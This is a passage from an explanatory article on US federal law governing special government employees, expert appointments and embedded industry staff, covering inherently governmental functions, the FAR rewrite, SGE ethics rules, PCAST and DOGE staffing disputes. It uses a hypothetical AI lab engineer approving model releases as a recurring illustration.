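# Special government employees and embedded industry staff exercising governmental authority

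## What the law reserves for government employees

A special government employee is a federal officer or employee whom a United States agency takes on, paid or unpaid, for temporary duties of no more than 130 days in any 365. They face lighter conflict-of-interest rules than permanent staff. Embedded industry staff are people who work inside an agency while they keep a job, pay, shares or a right of return at a private company. The same person can be both. Agencies bring in such people for skills they cannot easily hire, and many of them only advise, test or build things. Legal problems arise when one of them exercises government power, for instance by cancelling a grant, giving orders to civil servants or issuing a licence. Since 2025, these problems have been the subject of lawsuits over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. They also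 matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, employ many of the people who understand those models best.

A federal contracting rule bars agencies from letting contractors approve licences. Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to approve or refuse the release of powerful AI models, and a lab engineer working there under an ordinary service contract reviewed a new model's safety tests and signed the approval. The agency would have broken the rule. If the agency had instead given the engineer a temporary appointment, the rule would not apply, even if the engineer did the same work and still owned shares in the lab. The criminal law on financial conflicts or the Constitution's rules on appointing officers may still prohibit the arrangement, but each has its own conditions and exceptions.

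### Inherently governmental functions

The contracting rule depends on the term "inherently governmental function", which Congress defined in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. The definition came out of an effort to contract out more work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), the bill began as the Freedom from Government Competition Act and required agencies to publish yearly lists of the commercial activities their own employees carried out. Congress defined the reserved functions to contrast them with the commercial ones.

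The definition alone is nearly circular, because it reserves for government employees the work that requires government employees. The Act then adds more useful detail. The definition covers work that requires discretion in applying federal authority or value judgments in federal decisions, such as binding the United States by contract, regulation or order, significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons, and directing federal employees. An order blocking the release of a model would easily qualify. Congress excluded gathering information and giving advice, opinions or recommendations to federal officials, along with routine internal work such as mail and building security.

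Congress later asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for a single consistent definition. In response, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), the part of OMB that sets contracting policy, issued Policy Letter 11-01, which keeps the FAIR Act's wording and adds two tests. Under the first, a function is inherently governmental if it involves powers that only a government holds. Under the second, a function is inherently governmental if the person doing it has discretion to commit the government to one of several courses of action and existing policies don't already narrow the choice. A correction in Justia's *Management and Budget Office February 13, 2012* (2012) clarifies that the letter covers both defence and civilian agencies.

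The letter also has a category of "critical" functions, which the Congressional Research Service describes as those an agency needs to perform and keep control of its mission. Contractors may do some of this work if the agency keeps enough capable staff of its own. An agency that relied on labs for all its model testing would arguably fall short of that requirement, even if a civil servant signed every decision.

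For day-to-day purposes the working list is in subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The version in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* (2025) has twenty entries and is expressly incomplete. Four of them bear directly on outsiders in government:

- determining agency policy, such as deciding how regulations apply;
- approving federal licensing actions and inspections;
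- directing and controlling federal employees;
- awarding, administering and terminating contracts.

A second, broad list sets out what contractors may generally do. They may prepare analyses and strategy options for agency staff who are developing policy, help to develop regulations, give officials legal advice and provide inspection services. So a lab's staff could, as contractors, test a model, help to draft the standard for judging it, explain the statute to the official in charge and recommend a decision that the official might only have to sign.

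The FAR has a safeguard against this. Before an agency invites bids, the official who wants the services must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. That determination should emphasise how far the arrangement restricts the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. This test rightly looks at substance, but the agency applies it in advance, to work it already wants to buy. OMB officials may review and change the determination, though the subpart does not require them to.

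### What the FAR rewrite changed

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, which ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began by issuing "model deviations", interim texts that agencies adopt in place of the codified rules. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows that the changes to subpart 7.5 are nearly all stylistic, such as replacing "shall" with "must" and nouns with verbs.

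The old entry on agency policy gave the example of determining the content and application of regulations, and the new entry mentions only their application. An agency that let a contractor decide what a regulation should require would still have a weak legal case, because the list remains expressly incomplete and the FAIR Act separately treats binding the government by regulation as a reserved function. But a contractor's lawyer has a slightly better argument than before. The Council also deleted subpart 7.3, which had set rules for competitions between agency staff and companies and had repeated the policy that government personnel perform inherently governmental activities. Section 7.503 still bans contracting out those activities.

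*Subpart 7.5* of the codified FAR still had the old wording in the edition effective on 13 March 2026. But Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that virtually all federal agencies had adopted the deviations, so most contracting officers were probably working from the new wording by then.

On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council proposed to make its rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) permanent, in what OMB (2026) called the first of three releases of proposed rules. The proposal, FAR Case 2026-002, would move the provisions on inherently governmental functions from Part 7 to Part 37, which covers service contracts. Part 37 already had some of this material in its interim version. Michele Sharpe, then the Treasury's acting senior procurement executive, told the department's contracting staff in *Class Deviation No. 2026-00001* (2025) that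 a new subpart 37.3 contained a short ban on contracting for these functions and the related oversight duties. The long list of functions and the exemptions were still in Part 7. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) concludes that the proposal keeps the substantive standard. The Council set a comment deadline of 23 July 2026, and the rule was not final when Schwabe wrote.

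Another proposal in the same batch, which could matter more in the long run, would create a "sunset" for FAR provisions that no statute requires. Schwabe describes an expiry after four years unless the Council renews the provision, while Wiley describes periodic public reviews to implement the executive order's five-year sunset. Both firms say the text stays in the FAR until a rulemaking removes it. The FAIR Act's definition would survive any such review because it is in a statute. The FAR's twenty examples look more vulnerable, since much of that detail appears to come from regulation.

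The overhaul amends the FAR and seems to have left Policy Letter 11-01 unchanged. There is no clear sign that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy has withdrawn the letter. The interim Part 37 did drop a subpart that referred to an older letter, 93-1, on the oversight of service contracts.

### The exemption in FAR 7.502

The 2025 rewrite also left the main gap in the codified FAR in place. Under section 7.502, subpart 7.5 applies to all contracts for services but not to services obtained through "personnel appointments, advisory committees, or personal services contracts issued under statutory authority". Under a personal services contract, the government supervises the contractor's workers as if they were its own employees. Sharpe notes that agencies still may not use such contracts unless a statute specifically authorises them.

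The exemption is sensible because the subpart covers buying services, and appointing an employee is not a purchase. Someone with a federal appointment takes an oath, answers to a federal supervisor and faces criminal penalties for taking part in a matter in which he or she has a financial interest. Contractors are mostly outside that system, so Congress and OMB had grounds to treat them differently. Advisory committees are also an easy case because their members normally only advise.

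The exemption depends only on legal status, so this rule allows an appointee on leave from the company that built an AI model to approve its release, but not a contractor with no stake in any AI company. The FAIR Act's definition does not prevent this, because it calls for "Federal Government employees" without any condition about who else employs them. The written determination is also not required for appointments, so subpart 7.5 does not make any official record whether an appointee's outside employer could restrict his or her judgment.

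A defender of the present arrangement would argue that ethics law is a better place than a purchasing regulation to deal with outside loyalties, which is reasonable. This leaves ethics law and the Constitution as the only safeguards once the agency has made the appointment, and ethics law is least strict for temporary staff.

The exemption only lifts a prohibition. To approve anything, an appointee still needs authority from a statute or from a valid delegation by an official who has it. The Congressional Research Service points out that even if a judge declared a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch would not necessarily have to stop contracting it out.

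### Contractors, employees and officers

A contractor is a company or person that sells services to the government under a contract. The FAR and the terms of the contract govern the relationship. The people who do the work usually remain employees of the company, which hires, pays and can dismiss them.

For most purposes of civil service law, section 2105 of Title 5 of the United States Code defines an employee as someone who has been appointed by an authorised federal official, performs a federal function under authority of law, and is supervised by a federal official. Pay is not a condition, so an unpaid appointee can qualify. Title 5 governs hiring and employment, while the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes in Title 18 govern outside interests and separately define the special government employee.

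An officer of the United States holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. The courts have developed this test case by case. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. Under Title 5, an officer is also an employee. If the power to approve AI models belonged to a continuing post and amounted to significant authority, the engineer's ordinary hiring papers would not be enough, even if the engineer had no financial conflicts of interest.

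These categories do not correspond exactly to the ways people enter an agency. "Special government employee" is a status under ethics law, not a method of hiring, so someone hired through an expert appointment can also hold that status. A worker on detail, meaning on temporary loan, can be formally employed by one organization while taking instructions from another.

| Route | Who employs the person | Who pays | How long | Authority the post may carry |
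|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service contract | A company | The company, out of the contract price | The term of the contract | Advice and support, but no inherently governmental functions |
| Personal services contract | A contractor on paper, with agency supervision | The agency, through the contract | Set by the contract and the authorising statute | Outside the ban in subpart 7.5; limits depend on the authorising statute |
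| Expert or consultant appointment | The agency | The agency, or nobody | Temporary or intermittent | Specialist work and advice; personnel rules bar final decisions on policy |
| Special government employee | The agency | The agency, or nobody | No more than 130 days in any 365 | The lawful duties of the post |
| Detail from an outside organisation | Usually the home organisation; status at the agency varies | The home organisation, the agency or both | Set by the authorising statute | Depends on the statute and the assignment |
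| Regular civil service appointment | The agency | The agency | Usually indefinite | The lawful duties of the post |
| Appointment as an officer | The government | The government | A continuing position, sometimes with a fixed term | Significant authority |

The source of a person's pay is a poor guide to what they may decide. A contract worker is not allowed to approve a licence, even if federal money covers their whole wage. An unpaid special government employee who still draws a company salary may be allowed to, if the position includes that duty and neither ethics law nor the Appointments Clause prevents it.

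## Special government employee status

Subpart 7.5 does not apply to appointees, so ethics law has to address any outside loyalties they bring into an agency. How strict that law is depends largely on whether the appointee is a special government employee (SGE), a category Congress created in 1962. According to *Federal Workforce* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the aim was to loosen some ethics rules so that agencies could hire outside experts for occasional service.

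### The definition in 18 U.S.C. 202(a)

Section 202(a) of Title 18, the federal criminal code, sets the conditions for SGE status. In the text printed in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), an SGE must first be "an officer or employee" of the executive or legislative branch, an independent agency or the District of Columbia. That excludes contractors. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which supervises ethics in the executive branch, explains in *Special Government Employees* that the ethics laws generally do not cover independent contractors. The wording also allows an SGE to be an officer in the constitutional sense, so SGE status does not determine whether the Appointments Clause applies to a post.

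The agency must also have "retained, designated, appointed, or employed" the person, which covers nearly every way of joining the federal staff. The purpose must have been for the person "to perform" temporary duties on no more than 130 days. The words "to perform" refer to what the agency plans at the start, regardless of what the person later does.

The work may be full-time or intermittent, paid or unpaid. Someone who works five days a week for 26 weeks qualifies, with exactly 130 days, and so does someone who works one day a month for years. The 130-day limit applies to any 365 consecutive days, so a new calendar year does not reset the count. Section 202(a) also doesn't restrict the count to one agency, which suggests that days at several agencies add up.

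### Estimating and counting the days

The agency decides whether someone is an SGE before the work begins. Cusick (2007), then OGE's director, told agency ethics officials in *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* to make a good-faith estimate of the days the person would serve over the coming year. That estimate is conclusive for the year, even if the person works more than 130 days. When the year ends, the agency makes a new estimate, which must take the previous year's experience into account.

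This is OGE's interpretation of a criminal statute, and a court could interpret the statute differently. But it fits the forward-looking wording of the definition, and it prevents people's past conduct from becoming a crime retroactively.

The counting rules are stricter than they first appear. Since 1963 the executive branch has counted part of a day as a full day, and weekends and holidays count like any other day. Cusick added some guidelines for small tasks:

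- If the government pays for any part of a day, the whole day counts, even if the person only filled in forms.
- Unpaid paperwork and scheduling do not count.
- A brief unpaid message does not count, even on a matter of substance.
- A short spell of unpaid reading at home or at the person's usual office does not count.

Cusick described these as a rule of reason. An SGE who sends many messages in one day can't leave that day out of the count just because each message was short.

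In the same month, the Justice Department's lawyers specifically rejected a more generous way of counting days, according to the Office of Government Ethics. The Defense Department had wanted to count eight hours of work as one day, even if the person spread them over several days. Someone who worked two hours a day on 100 days would have served 25 days under that method, but has served 100 under the one that survived. The Justice Department understood the dispute to concern only the separate 60-day threshold, which is explained below.

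For example, a lab engineer might join an agency for three days a week. The agency expects the project to last 40 weeks, so it estimates 120 days of work and she starts as an SGE. The project then overruns and she works for the full year.

| Point in the year | Days served | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | The estimate of 120 days makes her an SGE |
| End of week 20 | 60 | Last point at which the 60-day exceptions apply |
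| Start of week 21 | 61 | Tighter limits on representing outsiders before her own agency |
| Second working day of week 44 | 131 | No change of status, if the estimate was made in good faith |
| End of week 52 | 156 | The agency must make a new estimate |

The lighter rules still cover the 26 days she works beyond the 130. If the agency also wants her three days a week in the second year, it can't credibly estimate 130 days or fewer, so it would have to make her a regular employee or cut her schedule. Two days a week would total 104 days, but two and a half would total 156 again, because a half day counts as a full one.

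The result is different if the agency knew from the start that it needed her all year. An estimate of 120 days would then not have been in good faith and would lose the protection that Cusick described. She would arguably have been a regular employee from her first day, and her lab salary could have been illegal throughout. This would be hard to prove because it depends on what officials expected at the time. The day counts may not help much. Four of the five agencies GAO examined for its 2016 audit said supervisors were generally responsible for tracking days, and the fifth let SGEs track their own.

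The best-known recent dispute over day counting concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) questioned how many days he had worked, arguing that SGEs have more flexible ethics rules because they are meant to serve briefly. The Daily Signal reported in March 2026 that his term had ended because he was limited to 130 days, which he had not served consecutively. Under OGE's interpretation, reaching day 130 would not by itself have ended his job or his SGE status before the year was out. The White House could also have kept him on as a regular employee, under stricter ethics rules.

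### Which rules are relaxed

Three criminal statutes account for most of the difference between an SGE and a regular employee. Section 203 of Title 18 restricts taking pay for representing someone before the government, including a share of the fees for representation by someone else. Section 205 restricts acting as another person's agent or attorney before the government, with or without pay. Section 209 restricts outside pay for government work.

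| Statute | Regular employee | SGE | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 203: pay for representation | Generally barred in matters where the United States is a party or has an interest | Barred only in matters with specific parties that the SGE worked on for the government or, after 60 days' service, that are pending in his or her own agency | Generally not covered |
| Section 205: acting for others | Generally barred, even without pay | The same narrower bar as under section 203 | Generally not covered |
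| Section 209: outside pay for government work | Barred for salaried staff | Fully exempt | Generally not covered |

Section 203(c), as published on govinfo, bars an SGE from only two kinds of matter. The first is any matter with specific parties, such as a contract or an enforcement case, in which the SGE has taken part "personally and substantially" for the government, including by giving advice or a recommendation. The second is any matter with specific parties that is pending in the SGE's own department or agency, unless the SGE has served there for no more than 60 of the preceding 365 days. Section 205(c) has the same 60-day exception.

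The 60-day count includes only days already served, so a good-faith estimate offers no protection here. Suppose the engineer's lab is negotiating to sell software to the agency where she works. During her first 20 weeks, she may negotiate for the lab if she has not worked on the contract as a government employee. Once she serves a 61st day, in week 21, she must stop. She may still represent the lab before other agencies, which a regular employee generally could not do.

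Sections 203 and 205 also do not restrict SGEs in matters without specific parties. If the engineer's agency were drafting a testing standard for every AI company, these sections would not stop her from arguing for the lab's position on it, even if she had helped write the draft. Section 208, the criminal statute on financial conflicts, is more likely to keep her from working on the draft.

Other ethics rules also use a 60-day threshold. A senior SGE who served fewer than 60 days in the year before leaving is exempt from one of the "cooling-off" rules on contacting the former agency. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) describes a similar threshold in the ban on accepting speaking and writing fees. Up to 60 days of service, the ban covers only matters with specific parties in which the SGE takes part. After that, it covers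 the SGE's official duties more broadly.

Section 209 has no such threshold. An SGE may draw a company salary for hours spent working for the government, from day 1 through day 130. Congress allowed this because it wanted to attract people who did not intend to give up their main jobs. Cusick cites a 1963 memorandum by Attorney General Robert Kennedy that describes these people as those "whose principal employment is outside the Government". Before the 1962 law, candidates for part-time committees had repeatedly turned down invitations to serve.

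The exemption from section 209 is hard to object to for a professor who attends four meetings a year, because the university can keep paying a salary and nobody has to work out which hours belong to whom. It is easier to object to when the engineer spends three days a week at the agency. If her government post is unpaid, the lab is paying for all her government work, and her pay and promotion still depend on her managers at the lab. Section 209 exists to keep regular employees out of that position.

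Other rules apply to SGEs much as they do to regular employees. SGEs may not take bribes, use their office to benefit a company they belong to, or exploit nonpublic information. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concludes that the standards of conduct generally treat SGEs like other employees and that the large difference is in the rules on representing third parties.

### Where an SGE's authority comes from

Section 202(a) defines a special government employee (SGE) only "for the purpose of" sections 203, 205, 207, 208 and 209, all of which are ethics provisions. Neither the definition nor those provisions grant governmental authority, so an SGE, like any other appointee, needs a statute or a valid delegation to exercise it.

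Being an SGE doesn't reduce a person's authority either. If a department head lawfully delegates the approval of models to a position, an SGE in that position can approve them until the delegation or the appointment ends. Working past the 130th day would not cancel the approvals, since the day count affects only which ethics rules apply.

GAO's findings on DOGE show that SGEs can hold different kinds of jobs. Four of the SGEs it identified held Schedule C appointments, which are political posts for people who help determine policy or work closely with an agency's leaders. Two others held Schedule A appointments, which agencies can use for temporary posts that are hard to fill by examination. Elon Musk was also an SGE, as a senior adviser in the White House Office. Each person's lawful authority depended on the post and the delegations attached to it.

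Informal influence is not a source of legal authority either. When Sacks changed roles, an adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would "always be" the President's AI and crypto czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*), which may be a fair description of his standing with the President.

### Advisory committees and PCAST

Most SGEs sit on boards and advisory committees, where questions about their governmental authority seldom arise. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* distinguishes SGEs from committee members who serve as representatives. An SGE is a federal employee whom an agency appoints for his or her own expert judgment and expects to be impartial. A representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a union, and everyone on the committee is supposed to know it. Representatives aren't federal employees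 in that role, so the conflict-of-interest statutes generally do not apply to them.

Agencies appoint both special government employees (SGEs) and representatives to advisory committees. The Department of Energy's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* describes most of the department's committee members as one or the other. A chip company's chief executive could therefore sit on a committee as an SGE, who must stay out of some matters that affect the company, or as a representative, whose job is to argue for the industry.

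The distinction matters for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the President and includes several of the most powerful people in AI. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177, and the Federal Register (2025) records that a second order continued it that September. The order allows up to 24 members. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists the first 13, whom the President named in March 2026. They include:

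- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta;
- Sergey Brin, former president of Google's parent company, Alphabet;
- Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chip companies Nvidia and AMD;
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle;
- Marc Andreessen, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Only one of the 13 advisers was a university scientist, compared with eight of the 15 people who served on the council in the first Trump administration. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) found that all 13 had a financial interest in AI. Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser.

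The members from the AI industry are probably SGEs, but the public record does not clearly confirm it. The best evidence is the Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), which governed the council in President Trump's first term. Under it, all members except the director of the White House science office "shall be appointed as special Government employees". The charter also described the council's duties as solely advisory. The White House's 2025 order, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, repeats the charter's terms on pay and travel almost word for word. Members receive no pay, and their travel expenses follow the rules for people "serving intermittently in the government service", a description that fits an SGE better than a representative.

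Some evidence points the other way. The Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* quotes the order as calling for "distinguished individuals and representatives" from outside government. A lawyer could cite the word "representatives" to defend appointing a chief executive as a representative of the industry. But the phrase reads more like a loose description of eminent people than a choice of legal status, and a charter or the appointment papers would be better evidence of that status.

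If the council's members are SGEs, the rules restrict them little. A member who attends a handful of meetings and reads the papers at home will serve far fewer than 60 days. Huang could keep his Nvidia salary under section 209. He could also continue to represent Nvidia before federal agencies, except in a specific-party matter he had worked on as a council member. If the members are representatives, those limits do not apply. In either case the council can only make recommendations, and an official with the authority to restrict or permit a model would have to make that decision.

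### How many SGEs there are

GAO's 2016 audit has the most detailed government-wide count. In December 2014 there were 40,424 SGEs, of whom 1,138, about 3 per cent, were experts or consultants who did not serve on boards. These non-board SGEs matter most here because they work inside agencies on ordinary business. Agencies used about 2,000 of them a year on average over the ten years to 2014, ranging from roughly 500 in 2013 to roughly 3,100 in 2009. According to a survey by the Office of Government Ethics, 48 of 135 agencies employed at least one expert or consultant SGE in 2015.

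All these figures depend on agencies labelling their staff correctly, and GAO found that three of the five agencies it examined had trouble doing so. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could not easily tell which of its SGEs served on boards. The State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had misidentified some people. GAO blamed poor coordination inside the agencies and confusion about what the designation meant. It recommended that HHS fix its data, and HHS documented a solution seven years later, in June 2023.

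OGE was less worried, having surveyed ethics officials and concluded that agencies had no systematic problem with data on expert and consultant SGEs. The survey is fairly weak reassurance because it relied on agencies' own reports, and agencies that misunderstand the designation may not know they have a problem. However, GAO also examined 23 OGE reviews of agency ethics programmes from fiscal years 1998 to 2014 and found no issues specific to non-board SGEs.

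GAO's 2026 report on DOGE covers a much smaller group and reveals larger gaps. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026, at least 27 of whom were SGEs. All of these SGEs except Musk held their SGE positions at agencies outside the Executive Office.

The true number could be much higher. Agencies gave GAO no information on SGE status for more than 150 of the 206 people, including 127 with the title of digital services expert or consultant. GAO could establish the status of about 50 people at most, and roughly half of those were SGEs. That proportion can't be applied to the rest, since the agencies that answered may not be typical. The common impression that SGEs were a small minority of DOGE's staff also has no firm basis.

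Records of basic ethics training were also incomplete. Nine agencies supplied information on 64 people and reported that 49 had completed the training, eight of them after the 90-day deadline. Some of the others were on loan, and officials said their home agencies were responsible for training them. Ten agencies had not provided the requested information by late July 2026, and the Executive Office did not provide its training records. OGE told GAO that it had not reviewed an ethics programme in the Executive Office since 2023. It does not plan to review the one at DOGE's White House unit in the next four years, because the temporary organisation inside that unit closed on 4 July 2026.

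### Capping or publishing SGE service

Congress could turn the 130-day estimate into a hard cap or require agencies to publish who serves as an SGE and for how long. A cap would address Warren's objection directly. Short service justifies the lighter rules, but someone can currently work 156 days or more in a year and remain under them.

The main argument against a cap is that experts who risk losing their outside salary halfway through a project may decline to start, the same concern that led Congress to create the category. A cap would also make the criminal law depend on a count of days that is uncertain in borderline cases. The engineer's lab salary could become illegal on day 131, and whether she had reached day 131 might depend on how long she spent on email one Sunday. People in that position would have a reason to undercount, and in many agencies only a supervisor would check.

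A gentler version would require the agency to reassess at day 130 and, if the work is going to continue, move the person to regular status from a set date. No one would suddenly be committing a crime, and the agency would have to acknowledge that the post was no longer temporary.

Publication also has drawbacks. Some advisers would not want their names on a public list, particularly in contentious fields, and agencies that struggle to identify their SGEs would publish errors. The great majority of the 40,000 people on a full roster would be committee members who only advise. A list limited to SGEs who don't serve on boards would have had a manageable 1,138 names in December 2014. To be useful, it would need to give each person's post, outside employer and days served, and any authority an official has delegated to that post.

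## Expert appointments and personal services contracts

Section 3109 of Title 5 lets agencies bring in experts and consultants, temporarily or occasionally, without the usual civil service hiring process. Many of the special government employees (SGEs) who work outside boards and committees probably enter government this way. An agency can appoint a specialist as a federal employee or contract with an organisation that supplies one. Agency staff can direct an appointed expert's daily work, but generally not a contract worker's unless a statute allows it. Regulations bar appointed experts from making final policy decisions.

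### The two uses of section 3109

The section began as part of the Administrative Expenses Act of 1946. Its wording is confusing because it allows agencies to procure services "by contract" from both individuals and organisations. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO and rules on the legality of federal spending, decided in the late 1940s that an individual hired this way becomes a temporary federal employee. When an agency contracts with an organisation, the people who do the work remain that organisation's employees.

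The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, wrote the detailed rules for appointments in *Expert and Consultant Appointments* (1995). The rules are in part 304 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose *Coverage* (1995) provision limits them to people whom an agency appoints under section 3109. They do not apply to contracts or to experts whom an agency appoints under another law.

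An agency can use section 3109 only if an appropriation or another statute authorises it to. According to an instruction that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in August 2023, most of the department has had permanent authority since a 1992 appropriations act. Within HHS, the Food and Drug Administration had none, and the Indian Health Service had it only through the 2023 budget. Across the government, this condition does little to limit hiring because many statutes grant the authority. By 2007 the U.S. Code's cross-references to section 3109 listed 161 provisions authorising its use.

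The same instruction distinguishes an expert, who does unusually difficult work in a particular field, from a consultant, who mainly gives advice. Either can serve for up to a year, or intermittently with no time limit. The agency may pay them up to a ceiling linked to senior officials' salaries, or nothing if they waive pay in writing beforehand.

Limits on reappointment are meant to keep these jobs temporary. A full-time expert can do substantially the same work at HHS for no more than two years. Part-time or intermittent experts can return every year if they work no more than 130 days, or 1,040 hours, in each year of service. The 130-day figure matches the limit for SGEs, but reappointment depends on the time actually worked, not the agency's initial estimate. The lab engineer in the last section, who worked 156 days in her first year, could have only one more year if she was unpaid. For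 paid part-time staff, HHS can instead apply a lifetime cap on earnings. HHS can still reappoint someone who has reached these limits to do demonstrably different work.

### What an appointed expert may not do

Section 304.103(b) lists the purposes for which an agency must not use section 3109. It may not appoint an expert or consultant:

- to a post that requires appointment by the President or belongs to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career and political managers;
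- to do managerial or supervisory work;
- to make final decisions on substantive policies;
- to act in the agency's chain of command in other ways, such as approving financial transactions or personnel actions.

The wording is the same in the 2019 Code of Federal Regulations and in a June 2026 copy of its *Expert and Consultant Appointments*. The General Services Administration's *Appointment of Consultants to FACA* summarises the remaining restrictions. Agencies may not use these appointments to do the work of regular employees, to cover staff shortages, or solely as a step towards a career job.

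The regulation also allows an expert to lead a team or direct the specific project for which the agency hired him or her. It lets an agency appoint someone who is waiting for a presidential appointment to become final, so a nominee can start work as an adviser before taking office.

Under these rules, the engineer could direct a project to test a new AI model and recommend whether to approve it. She could not set the standard that every model must meet, since that would be a final decision on substantive policy. She probably could not approve a single model either, though that case is slightly harder. The agency's lawyers might argue that she was only applying a policy someone else had made, but the rule also keeps experts out of the chain of command, and approving a licence is much like approving a financial transaction.

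This is a much clearer limit on authority than anything in the rules for SGEs, but agencies can easily avoid it because it applies only to appointments under section 3109. If the agency instead gave the engineer a Schedule A or Schedule C post, as agencies did for some DOGE staff, part 304 would not apply. HHS also has several alternatives of its own, including a public health statute for special consultants.

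Some departments set stricter limits. The Department of Justice's *HR Order DOJ 1200.1* (2000) also rules out section 3109 for continuing positions and for work that competitively hired staff can properly do. A management official must certify each appointment. If the expert will work directly for the head of a component, such as a bureau or division, the next official up must certify it.

### Amy Gleason's appointment at HHS

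In late February 2025 the White House confirmed that Amy Gleason was DOGE's acting administrator, according to WBHM's *Amy Gleason is the acting administrator of DOGE, the White House says*. On 4 March she signed papers for a second job, at HHS. Marcus (2025) reported in *The Independent*'s *Amy Gleason* that the papers described the role as "expert / consultant".

The papers became public through a lawsuit that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and other groups brought over DOGE's access to personal data. The government asked to file them under seal, but Judge John Bates refused, partly because the signers' links with DOGE were already widely known. emptywheel's *DOJ Confesses They Hid Alleged DOGE Administrator Amy Gleason Under the Bed* (2025), a post on a blog very critical of the administration, reproduces the filings. An HHS official declared that two employees of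 the US DOGE Service, the White House unit at the centre of DOGE, had been on detail to HHS since early February. HHS had hired both directly on 4 March, and both had kept their White House jobs.

The direct hires helped the government's defence. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose personal records without consent, but it lets the agency share them with its own officers and employees who need them for their duties. If DOGE staff were HHS employees, the government could argue that HHS had only shared records internally. An expert appointment is a convenient way to make someone an agency employee because it doesn't require competitive hiring.

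It is unclear whether HHS gave Gleason a role that part 304 forbids. The title "expert / consultant" suggests an appointment under section 3109 but does not prove it, because HHS can appoint experts and consultants under other laws. The same ambiguity affects GAO's count of DOGE personnel with expert or consultant titles.

Even if HHS used section 3109, Gleason's leadership of DOGE would not in itself have broken the rule, because that was a separate job in the White House and part 304 restricts only the work for which HHS could appoint her. A breach would require duties at HHS such as supervising staff or approving spending. The account of events in Bates's *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) does not mention any final decision by Gleason at HHS. It records that HHS gave her access to a contracting system on 24 February, eight days before she signed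 her papers. Bates described her employment status at that point as uncertain and dated her hiring to 5 March.

In a separate case that March, she swore that she was a full-time employee of the US DOGE Service, oversaw all its staff and reported to the White House chief of staff. emptywheel points out that she did not mention HHS. Both jobs could have been real, since a consultant can work occasionally. But the more of her work was for DOGE, the weaker the government's claim that HHS was sharing data with one of its own staff.

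Bates held that appointment papers do not settle which agency employs someone for Privacy Act purposes. Under an appeals court precedent, *Judicial Watch v. Department of Energy* (2005), a court must consider all the circumstances, including the type of work, where the person does it and who supervises it. One DOGE worker had held eight appointments at once, and Bates found it implausible that anyone could faithfully serve so many employers. He reasoned that such arrangements tend to align a worker's interests with DOGE's and make it more likely that DOGE is the real supervisor.

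He nonetheless declined to rule for either side because the record was incomplete, and ordered HHS to disclose how many agencies each of its DOGE workers had served at the same time. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026) correctly identifies employment status as the central question, but it also states that the unions had adequately proved a conflict with privacy law, an issue the opinion left open.

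The reasoning could also affect embedded industry staff. Bates cited a Supreme Court decision on public records that treats consultants as comparable to agency staff when they don't represent their own interests or another client's. An expert whom a lab still pays might fail such a test, even with a valid federal appointment.

### Why personal services contracts need a statute

The second use of section 3109 is an exception to a general ban on personal services contracts. The FAR's *Personal services contracts* (2026), in force from 13 March 2026, prohibits agencies from awarding them unless a statute specifically authorises it. It explains that the government must normally hire its employees under civil service laws, and that contracting for the same labour circumvents those laws. The interim Part 37 keeps this ban.

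Personal services contracts were common in the executive branch until the late nineteenth century, and the reasons for restricting them have changed several times. The first restriction came from an 1882 appropriations law. In 1926 the Comptroller General interpreted it to mean that agencies could not contract for work that a current or newly hired civil servant could do. In 1943 the Comptroller General objected that a contractor would choose the workers, although civil service law required federal officials to appoint them. Critics also argued that these contracts let agencies evade limits on staff numbers, a concern that appears in a 1953 decision.

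The modern test for an unlawful contract came from a dispute at NASA. A union of federal employees sued over technical support contracts at the Goddard space centre, and the court referred the question to the Civil Service Commission, which then oversaw federal employment. Leo Pellerzi, the commission's general counsel, responded in the late 1960s that a contract broke the personnel laws if it had all six features he listed, each to a substantial degree.

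Anthony Mondello, who also served as the commission's general counsel, supplemented this opinion in August 1968. He wrote that the decisive issue was whether the contract created what amounted to an employer-employee relationship. He focused on supervision, one of the three elements in the statutory definition of a federal employee.

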